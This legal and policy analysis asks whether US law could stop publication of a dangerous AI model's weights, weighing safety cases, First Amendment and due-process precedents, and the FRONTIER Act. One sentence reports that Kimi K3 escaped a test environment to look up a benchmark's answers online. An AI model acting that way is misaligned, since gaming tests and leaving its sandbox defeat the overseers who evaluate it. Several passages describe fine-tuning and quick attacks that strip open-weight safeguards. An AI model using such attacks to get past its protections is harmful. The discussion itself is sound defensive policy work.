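The developer could answer with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a release is safe enough. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. For AI, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes the aim as showing that the likelihood of catastrophe in a particular setting is below an acceptable threshold. No frontier developer had published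 a safety case by January 2025. Anthropic's later reports on sabotage risk, which METR reviewed, come close to being safety cases.

A safety case divides one main claim into smaller ones that people can check. The main claim for Model M might be that publishing its weights leaves less than a 9.1% chance of danger. One smaller claim could be that novices do no better with Model M, even after specialists have removed its safeguards, than with an existing open model. Another could be that the evaluator's positive result came from a specific flaw in the test. A third could be that the testers had as much time and computing power as a serious attacker would. An official who rejected the case would have to say which claim failed, which would help the developer much more than hearing that its safeguards are "inadequate".

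The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. A government-commissioned review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, largely because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI safety case therefore needs a reviewer whose job is to find faults in it, and who can run new tests rather than only check the paperwork.

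Good evidence can also take months to gather when it requires a large study with human participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes estimating a new model's danger from cheap benchmarks and keeping human trials for spot checks and alarming cases. That would save time, but the estimate would be unreliable wherever benchmark scores don't match how much the model helps people in practice, as happened in the 2025 laboratory trial.

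The developer of Model M couldn't repeat an eight-week trial in the 30 days before its planned release. If the law required it to answer an adverse finding before releasing the model, it would have to postpone the release or rely on weaker evidence. A developer that knew this would have a strong reason to begin independent testing months earlier, when it could still change the model easily and had not yet promised anyone a release date.

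## What limits does the US Constitution set on stopping the publication of weights?

A low standard of proof makes sense for Model M but may be unconstitutional. If publishing weights counts as speech, the First Amendment lets the government stop it in advance only on very strong evidence, and a 29.6% chance of danger would almost certainly not be enough. If it doesn't count as speech, the main limits are the right to fair procedure and a rule against giving government power to private bodies. No American court appears to have ruled on weights, so we can only predict how the largely settled law on censorship and fair procedure would apply to an AI model.

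### Is computer code speech?

The nearest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s, US export rules required a licence to post encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program, challenged the rules, and in 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and the rehearing never happened. The opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* is therefore not binding precedent, though lawyers still cite it.

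Another appeals court considered the same rules in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and went further, holding that the First Amendment protects all source code because programmers can exchange ideas in it, much as musicians do in a score. But it didn't strike the rules down. It told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, which lets the government restrict speech to serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, as long as it doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

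The government can win under that test, as it did in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley had posted a program that decrypted DVDs. The appeals court in New York accepted that code can be speech when one programmer shares it with another, even as object code, the version a computer runs. It still upheld the ban on distributing the program, because the ban depended on the program's ability to unlock DVDs and not on any idea it conveyed.

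The latest ruling is less favourable to developers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who aren't licensed manufacturers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause, writing for the appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected the idea that all code is speech. Anyone seeking protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Judges should consider the type of code, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. The opinion adds that an act isn't speech just because it can teach something, and gives robbing a bank as an example.

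The court didn't decide whether gun files qualify. The company lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files contained or how people used them, and it had turned down a chance to add those facts. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to rule that the First Amendment covers code that communicates, with no further sign of expressiveness required. The Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond by October 26 (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). Meanwhile, the answer could depend on where a developer sues. The FRONTIER Act would send most challenges to Washington, D.C., where none of these rulings is binding.

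### Are weights expression or machinery?

Weights don't fit these cases neatly. Training produces them, so no programmer writes them line by line, and even specialists can't read them as they would source code.

Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, argue that releasing weights is conduct because weights are mainly functional and people don't use them to communicate with one another. *Governing AI R&D* likewise expects courts to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. It relies partly on the mistaken claim that the *Bernstein* court denied protection to object code. As Krause points out, the court expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about how people used it. The prediction about weights may still be right, since the *Defense Distributed* opinion compares code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical products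 even though they are full of information.

Supporters of open models emphasise scientific exchange. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), a response to a Commerce Department inquiry, argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of these models. Another comment, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, warned that export controls on weights might unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue. A Lawfare commentary discusses that warning but argues there is no general right to distribute weights.

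The scientific argument would work best for a university team that publishes a small model so that others can study its internal structure, which resembles what Bernstein wanted to do. The developer of Model M would find the argument harder to make, because most people who download a powerful model intend to run it. Under the *Defense Distributed* test, the developer should at least say in its complaint which researchers will study the weights and what they expect to learn.

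Another argument against blocking the weights relies on protection for the model's outputs. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends that protection, and Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. If they are right, blocking the weights might be like seizing a printing press. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* makes this comparison when criticising the filters that Anthropic added to Fable during its talks with Commerce. Early censors licensed presses and left everyone free to speak in the town square, but the law against censorship still developed. The Supreme Court has also protected the materials of publishing, striking down a special tax on paper and ink in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983).

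This argument works better for Model M than for many other dangerous models. Corley's program unlocked a DVD whether or not anybody read the code. A model that breaks into computers by itself would be much closer to that program than Model M is, because Model M's danger is that people could read its answers and follow them. To apply the FRONTIER Act's exception for publicly accessible information, Commerce would have to examine what those answers contain. The developer could argue that an order is therefore a restriction on content, for which courts usually demand a compelling reason and the least restrictive means.

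The government could reasonably reply by citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even if the advice consisted only of words. But that law covered help given to groups the government had named, while publishing weights helps anyone who downloads them.

### The first rulings on AI

Courts have said very little about AI and free speech. Lyons recounts that the first judge to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech was, at that early stage, "not prepared" to hold that it is. The case settled before she had to decide.

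In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend a California law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data. The developer xAI had argued that the law unconstitutionally compelled it to speak. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the judge warned that xAI might still win, and the company has appealed. The appeal could affect even a system in which a failed test leads only to advice, because requiring a developer to publish an adverse finding, or its reasons for rejecting one, also compels speech.

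Some advocates are looking for a better test case. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, asking which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. Ball thinks the slogan "code is speech" is no longer enough.

Courts will most likely treat an order against publishing weights as a restriction on a functional product, and either apply intermediate scrutiny or find that the First Amendment doesn't apply. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). It assumed that forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States burdened speech, but upheld the law because of the risk that China would collect Americans' data. This prediction is less certain for Model M, because the danger lies in what people would learn from its answers.

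### Prior restraint

If a court treats weights as fully protected speech, an order against publishing them is a prior restraint, because it forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against the government 15 days after the first restraining order. Justice Potter Stewart, whose opinion later courts often follow, wrote that he couldn't say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

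The damage from Model M might be irreparable, but it isn't certain, and a weapon could take months to build. Under the formula *p* × *H*, a very large harm can make up for a low probability. The Supreme Court used a similar rule in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), when it upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders by weighing the gravity of an evil "discounted by its improbability". It later adopted a much stricter test for speech that advocates crime, and a court today would be reluctant to base a prior restraint on the *Dennis* formula.

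*Governing AI R&D* is more optimistic. It distinguishes a classic prior restraint, such as a ban on publishing AI research, from an administrative one, such as a licensing system for model releases. Even if courts decide that the First Amendment covers AI, it expects them to accept a licensing system with adequate procedural safeguards, which come from a case about a cinema.

Maryland used to require a state board to approve every film before anyone could show it. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, deliberately showed one without submitting it, although the state agreed that the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the system did too little to protect speech. If the board refused a film, the cinema had to go to court itself, and an earlier challenge had taken four months to get a first ruling and six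 months to win on appeal.

The Court set out what a lawful system would need. The censor must go to court and prove that the law doesn't protect the film. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation, and the court must reach a final decision promptly. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Court set time limits for cases in which customs officers seized obscene material. The officers had 14 days to start a court case, and the judge then had 60 days to decide it. Other systems may have different limits, but these are a useful guide.

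Fair procedure alone doesn't justify a ban. Maryland could ban an obscene film because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity. If the First Amendment does protect weights, the government would have to show that the danger from Model M justified the restraint, even if it provided a prompt hearing.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), however, the Supreme Court held that a city's permit system for large events in its parks didn't need the *Freedman* safeguards, because the city didn't base its decisions on what people would say. Clear standards and access to a court were enough. A judge who saw an order against Model M as restricting the model's function could apply that more lenient rule.

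### The designs under *Freedman*

Suppose a court does apply *Freedman* in full. The four procedures in the table would fare very differently.

| Procedure | Who has to go to court? | Restraint before a court can review the evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | The developer | Up to 45 days | Fails |
| Prohibition under the 2024 Senate bill | The developer | Until the office finishes its review, up to 90 days | Fails |
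| Court order under Anthropic's October draft | Commerce | None without a judge's order | Probably passes on procedure |
| Export-control letter of June 2026 | The developer, with most claims barred | No limit | Fails |

The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on Commerce in the department's own hearing, but *Freedman* requires a judge to make the decision. The bill delays review of the evidence for up to 45 days, about three times as long as the customs officers had to start a case, and sets no deadline for the ruling. The judge would also defer to Commerce, although judges in free-speech cases normally examine the facts themselves.

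The bill's rule against publishing first and contesting the order later could be another weakness. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a civil rights leader who had marched without a permit, because the city's permit law gave officials too much discretion. A person may ignore such a law and challenge it when prosecuted, but people generally have to obey a judge's injunction until a higher court lifts it.

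Congress could fix most of this by letting the Secretary suspend publication for 14 days, requiring Commerce to file a court case within that time, and giving the judge 60 days to decide without deferring to the department. The suspension would continue until the ruling. This would delay Model M's publication by up to 74 days, whereas the bill allows a 45-day provisional order and renewable 90-day orders. Congress could include these terms without conceding that weights are speech.

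A permanent ban could pass the *Freedman* test more easily than a temporary one, because *Freedman* mainly limits what officials can do before a judge rules. If Commerce proves its case with very strong evidence at a full hearing, the judge can issue an injunction with no end date. A 90-day suspension that an official can keep renewing while the developer looks for a court is vulnerable to challenge, even if 90 days sounds reasonable.

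The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion shows how a court might analyse an export licence for weights. The old encryption rules gave officials 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, but set no deadline after referral. Applicants also had no meaningful judicial review. The court found that these gaps violated *Freedman*. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic had similar gaps, although it concerned access to a model on the company's servers. A letter forbidding the publication of weights would raise the issue much more directly.

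### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing technical information about how a hydrogen bomb works. The information was in an article by Howard Morland, who had used public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it and lets officials ask a court for an injunction.

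Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 26. He accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide to building a bomb, and that only a country with considerable resources could build one. But he thought the article could help such a country move faster, and that wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear war. In *United States v. Progressive*, the best precedent for an order against Model M, the scale of the harm counted heavily even though its probability was low.

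It is also a weak precedent, because no appeals court ruled on it. The magazine asked the Supreme Court to make the appeals court move faster, and the Court refused in July, partly because the magazine had waited almost three months before seeking a quicker appeal. The appeals court heard arguments in September. A few days later, a Madison newspaper published a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

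The restraint had lasted just over six months, about as long as the cinema case that troubled the Court in *Freedman*. Although a judge had accepted the danger, the injunction became pointless once someone else published. An order against Model M would face the same problem if a foreign developer released an equally capable model.

### Secret patents

Secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 restrict technical information for much longer. Defence agencies can inspect US patent applications. If an agency concludes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the applicant to keep it secret and withholds the patent. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

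An order lasts up to one year, but officials can renew it any number of times if an agency finds that the national interest still requires it. In recent years about 6,000 orders have been in force at once, including some that are decades old. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and can claim compensation, first from the agency and then in court. Judges have no regular role in approving the order.

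Public pressure has sometimes gotten secrecy orders lifted faster than an appeal. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device. After the university and the press protested, the government withdrew the order within about two months. It also lifted an order on a voice scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai and three others, roughly half a year after imposing it.

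These orders show that the government can keep privately developed technology secret for decades, but they don't show that it could do the same with weights. The secrecy procedure is attached to a patent application, in which the inventor seeks a valuable government privilege, while Model M's developer isn't asking the government for anything. Courts have also never directly tested the secrecy system against the modern law on prior restraint. The compensation may be the most useful feature for an AI law, because it would make a long suspension fairer to a developer whose model later proves harmless.

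### What a developer is owed when the evidence is secret

Even if weights aren't speech, the Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is due by considering the importance of what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake, how far extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. This test is settled, but its results vary from case to case.

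The closest case on secret evidence involved Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals. In 2012 Ralls bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace used by the US Navy. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, told the company to stop work. President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. The text of the law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision.

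The appeals court in Washington ruled in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. Before losing its property, the company should have received notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence, and a chance to reply. The government could keep the classified evidence secret. The ruling did not overturn the President's order. The case settled in 2015 and the company sold the projects.

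Ralls already owned the projects, and the court rejected the government's argument that Ralls had given up its rights by buying them without first seeking clearance. Model M's developer owns its weights but might not have a protected right to publish them. *Governing AI R&D* treats the due-process risks to licensing as small and advises lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If the law allows release unless the government objects, a suspension takes away an entitlement the developer already had. If the law requires a licence, the government can argue that the developer had no entitlement before receiving one. A court may reject that argument if officials have invited the developer to rely on a favourable test.

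The August ruling for Anthropic shows that judges expect officials to hear from a company before acting against it when there is time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government should have heard from Anthropic before calling it a supply-chain risk, because the risk of error was serious and the government had not shown that the matter was urgent. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The case concerned a blacklisting, but an official who receives a report on Model M 27 days before the planned publication would find it equally hard to explain why there was no time for a reply.

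In a real emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. The FRONTIER Act broadly follows that rule. It also entitles the developer to all the information that Commerce relied on, which is more than *Ralls* requires and would be hard to provide if the evidence were classified.

The finding on Model M would probably be at least partly classified, because a detailed account of what the model got right could help someone make the weapon. Under *Ralls*, the government might disclose the score, the number of testers and a general description of the method, but keep the questions secret. The developer could then dispute the method but couldn't show that particular questions were flawed. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2011), the appeals court in California required more, holding that officials should have reduced the unfairness of using secret evidence against a charity,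 for example by writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the material. Courts in Washington don't have to follow that ruling. An AI law could remove the doubt by giving a few of the developer's lawyers and scientists access under strict secrecy rules. This would reveal little, since the developer's biologists may already know what Model M can do.

### Can a private evaluator stop a release?

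Many proposals rely on private evaluators, but a private company's finding probably can't bar release by itself. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the federal government may not give a private body the final say over what others may do. The Supreme Court established the rule in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), which struck down a law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree maximum working hours with representatives of most miners and bind every other producer to them. Similar agreements could set minimum wages in each district. The Court objected especially to giving this power to businesses whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a revised law under which producers proposed prices and a government commission approved or changed them.

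*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) applied this rule to a punishment. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that supervises stockbrokers and is overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA tried to expel Alpine, a Utah broker, in an expedited proceeding. The expulsion could have taken effect and put Alpine out of business before the SEC reviewed it. The appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to win its nondelegation claim. It let FINRA continue its own hearing, but stopped it from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The ruling was preliminary, and the court didn't hold that FINRA as a whole was unconstitutional.

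In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that agencies may use private help. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relied on a private company to estimate how much telephone companies should pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers. The Court held that this was lawful because the company worked under the FCC, which made the final decisions. Three days later, the Court told several appeals courts to reconsider their conflicting rulings on a private body that regulates horse racing. How much supervision the government must provide is therefore still unsettled.

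A law that banned Model M as soon as a private evaluator signed an adverse report would look a lot like the expulsion in *Alpine*. A hold of a few days while an official read the report would be easier to defend, because the developer would lose little if the official disagreed with it. The government already relies on private testing in other fields, such as when federal rules let employers use certain electrical equipment only if a recognised private laboratory has certified it. But the Labor Department recognises those laboratories, and a manufacturer that fails at one can go to another. This doctrine does not apply to a finding by CAISSI, because CAISSI is part of the government.

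The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the problem because the private evaluator only refers a dangerous model to the Secretary of Commerce, who makes the decision. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would also require Commerce to check an evaluator's independence and approve its test methods before licensing it. Commerce would have to withdraw the licence if the evaluator departed from its approved plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.

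The referral solves the constitutional problem only if the Secretary makes a real decision. If Commerce suspended every referred model within an hour, using the evaluator's wording, Model M's developer could argue that the private evaluator was still making the decision. The Secretary should therefore have staff who can question the test, receive the developer's reply and explain in writing why they accept or reject the finding. The developer should remain free to publish until the Secretary signs an order.

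## Do these designs work when the weights are to be published?

No order can recall a model's weights after publication, so a law can stop a dangerous release only beforehand. Publication also removes most of the protections that limit what the public can do with a model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and they warned that the results don't describe the public service. If OpenAI published the weights, anyone who removed the safeguards would have the models that AISI tested.

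A design that delays release needs a mitigation that can end the delay. A filter like the one that got Anthropic's models back online won't work for Model M, because people who download the weights will run them without it. The delay can end only if a safeguard built into the weights survives tampering, or if something changes in the outside world.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

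The most promising safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can unlock knowledge that the model never acquired. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, apparently more than any comparable earlier study had tried. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it weakened safeguards that the researchers had added after training.

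That is a good result for an experiment, but training on 300 million tokens wouldn't cost an attacker much. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), it takes about nine hours on one high-end chip for a model of that size. Finding suitable text would probably be harder than paying for the chip. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so filtering protects least against people who already have the right documents.

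### What Moonshot's cuts achieved

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a version of this on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3, the company's July model, with substantially more training. The extra training made the model steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

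Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

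The new training had added 57.2 percentage points to K3's score, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The most favorable description of this result is that the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If an official had suspended K3.1 Pro until it scored below 50%, this mitigation would not have come close. This is probably because exploiting a flaw takes much the same knowledge as finding and fixing one, so a developer can't remove the first skill without damaging the second. The filtering experiment suggests that dangerous biology may be easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge.

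Moonshot stated a more modest aim, which was to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, though nobody outside the company could check this at the time. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) has since reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June and the Kimi weights from November, a gap of about five months, which roughly fits Moonshot's description. But Mythos 5 is also one of the two models that the Commerce Department forced offline in June. Five months later, anyone could download a model that matched it on those tests, and Commerce could not take the downloaded copies offline by sending a letter.

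### Publishing a weaker model, or one that resists tampering

A developer could also publish a weaker model and keep the strong one on its servers. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the best example, because it was still weaker on average than a closed OpenAI model even after staff had trained it to be harmful. This is probably the most reliable mitigation for Model M, though the developer would lose part of what made the model worth releasing.

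Kimi shows why the weaker model needs a wide margin of safety. K3 scored 33.3% on the exploit test in July, and more training on the same base raised that to 81% by October. Very few organisations could repeat Moonshot's training, but a government or a well-funded company could. An evaluator who tries only a few days of fine-tuning will not find out how capable such a group could make the published model.

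Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards hard to remove. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested models with such protections and bypassed them with two quick attacks that need no fine-tuning. The protections made the models safer but left the harmful knowledge in place. The paper proposes a defence that trains a model against one of the two attacks, and reports that it also helps against fine-tuning. This is progress, but each new defence has to withstand every later attack, and a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

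### Hosted access first

Moonshot put K3 online as a service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government evaluators, tested it in between. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the leading models. On a simulated company network, it got 17 steps into an attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The evaluators still thought it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone gave it initial access. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that its safeguards didn't block any of the evaluators' work.

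Eleven days were enough to learn all that, but K3 drew new scrutiny in August, when it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A longer hosted period would catch more of these surprises while the developer could still respond, and it would cost the developer less than a full suspension. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who points out that companies like Moonshot still earn money by selling access to models whose weights they publish.

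The FRONTIER Act would permit this compromise, because an emergency order can restrict particular "channels of access". Commerce could suspend only the publication of Model M's weights and still let the developer sell the model as a service. Hosting the model first gives everyone time to find problems, but it doesn't make the weights safer to publish later.

The benefit of a delay therefore depends on what other people do with the time. AISI found in July that leading open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure. In half a year, software companies can use the closed models to find and fix many of the flaws that an open model would help attackers exploit. An order against a hacking model could sensibly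 end once they have done so. Nobody can immunize the public against a new pathogen in six months, so a delay of that length would achieve much less for Model M.

### Is the harm "imminent" if the attack is a year away?

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's October draft both require an imminent risk. Model M's developer would say that a slow attack isn't imminent, and its best precedent is *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that a surveillance law would expose their calls to foreign contacts. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't sue unless the injury was "certainly impending", and it was reluctant to rely on guesses about what independent people would decide. Predicting an attack with Model M also requires such guesses, because a stranger would have to want to kill people, get the materials and succeed in the laboratory.

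Commerce would have the better argument under the FRONTIER Act. *Clapper* concerned who may bring a lawsuit, while the text before the U.S. House of Representatives requires only the risk of mass harm to be "present or impending", so the deaths themselves can be further off. The Supreme Court read a similar phrase in a waste law, "imminent and substantial endangerment", that way in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996). It said that the threat must exist now, even if people don't feel its effects until later. The FRONTIER Act's rule for lifting an order also supports Commerce, because the test is whether the release would present an imminent risk without the order.

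Under this reading, almost any dangerous capability becomes imminent once a developer schedules a release, so the word "imminent" restricts little except when Commerce may act. That date can also come too late. If a developer announces a model and publishes its weights on the same morning, Commerce has no time to act between the risk becoming imminent and the weights becoming public.

Commerce must normally give notice before it issues a provisional order, which creates a similar race. A developer that hears on Monday that an order is coming on Friday can lawfully upload the weights on Tuesday. With open weights, Commerce will therefore nearly always have a reason to use the bill's exception for urgent cases. A better rule would still require notice but forbid publication during the few days the developer has to reply.

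### Should a judge let the weights out while the case continues?

Suppose Commerce has issued a final order against Model M, the developer has sued, and the case will take six months. The developer asks for a stay so it can publish in the meantime. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case, a judge considers whether the applicant is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would harm others, and where the public interest lies.

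With open weights, a stay would decide the case permanently, since published weights can't be recalled, while refusing one would only delay a developer that later wins. That delay would still cause a real, though limited, loss. The developer probably couldn't recover its lost income from the government, and if weights are speech, courts treat even a brief restriction on publishing them as irreparable harm.

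Judge Richard Posner reduced this kind of decision to a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). The judge multiplies the harm from each possible mistake by the chance of making it, and picks the smaller result. On the invented figures for Model M, a six-month delay costs $50 million, and publishing after one positive test has an expected loss of $296 million. If *q* is the developer's chance of winning the case, a stay is the better choice only when

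*q* × 50 > (1 − *q*) × 296, which means *q* > 296/346, or about 86%.

If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the government could end the danger by winning the case. If that cut the expected loss by 90%, to $29.6 million, the developer would need only a 37% chance of winning to justify a stay. The FRONTIER Act applies the same strict stay rule to published weights and hosted services, so the rule is about right for the former and much too strict for the latter.

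Few judges calculate like this, and the appeals court in Washington hasn't settled whether very serious harm on one side can make up for a weak legal case. The formula also assumes that a developer who wins in court should have been free to publish. But the developer might win because Commerce forgot to answer one of its criticisms, and Model M could still be dangerous. In such a case, *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993) lets judges send the decision back to the agency and leave it in force during repairs, if the flaw looks fixable and cancelling the decision would do too much damage.

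### A fast appeal is worth more than a stay

Quick court decisions are the developer's best protection. If the courts finish in two months instead of six, wrongly refusing a stay costs about $17 million instead of $50 million. The developer would then need a 95% chance of winning to justify a stay, but it would also need a stay much less. Each month saved is worth about $8 million if the model is harmless, and the public takes no extra risk unless the judges rush and get the answer wrong. The FRONTIER Act would set no deadline for either the trial court or the appeals court.

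The bill also leaves a gap if the developer wins in court. The losing side has 30 days to appeal, but the developer could publish the weights within minutes of a judge cancelling the order, so Commerce would have to ask for a stay before publication. The FBI faced the same problem in 1979, when a judge ordered it to give wiretap records to a Rhode Island newspaper. The appeals court in *Providence Journal v. FBI* suspended the disclosure because confidentiality would otherwise be "lost for all time". It didn't require the FBI to show that it would probably win, since a short wait would hardly hurt the newspaper. The FBI later won the appeal, which would have been worthless if the records had already been released.

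A judge in Washington could delay a ruling's effect for a week to allow time for the same request, and judges often do. A careful drafter would make that delay automatic. Commerce would also have to keep renewing its 90-day order during the appeal, because the developer could publish as soon as the order lapsed.

### Which open-weight developers does the FRONTIER Act cover?

Publishing weights counts as deployment under the bill, which defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. Lending the weights to a laboratory mainly for testing doesn't count. If a company already sells access to a model and then publishes the weights, the release can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new public report, including any risk assessment.

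A developer's size determines how much outside checking it faces. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes tiers based on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Required outside checks | Can Commerce issue an emergency order? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains only models with 10²⁶ operations or fewer | None | No |
| Trains a larger model | None | Yes |
| Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework | Yes |
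| Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed evaluator | Yes |

A developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a higher tier. A start-up that spends $5 billion on a model and gives it away might have almost no revenue, and so escape even the yearly audit. The revenue test therefore favours the companies whose releases are hardest to reverse. Only a few very large technology companies would need a licensed evaluator, and the 72-hour referral would apply to Model M only if its developer were one of them. If the developer were smaller, Commerce could still issue an order but would have to discover the danger itself.

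Some important open models probably fall outside the bill. OpenAI spent 2.1 million chip-hours training the larger gpt-oss model, according to its model card, which is well under 10²⁶ operations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. By the same rule of thumb as before, its initial training would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of data to reach the threshold, ten times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2. Later reinforcement learning adds an unknown amount. Even so, K3.1 Pro may not be a "frontier model" under the bill, although Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the top open-weight model in the world.

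### Copies and descendants

Unless Commerce decides otherwise, an emergency order also covers any version of the model that someone makes by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the weights. It also applies to new models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, if their development began after the order. Without this rule, the developer of Model M could make a trivial change and publish the result under another name.

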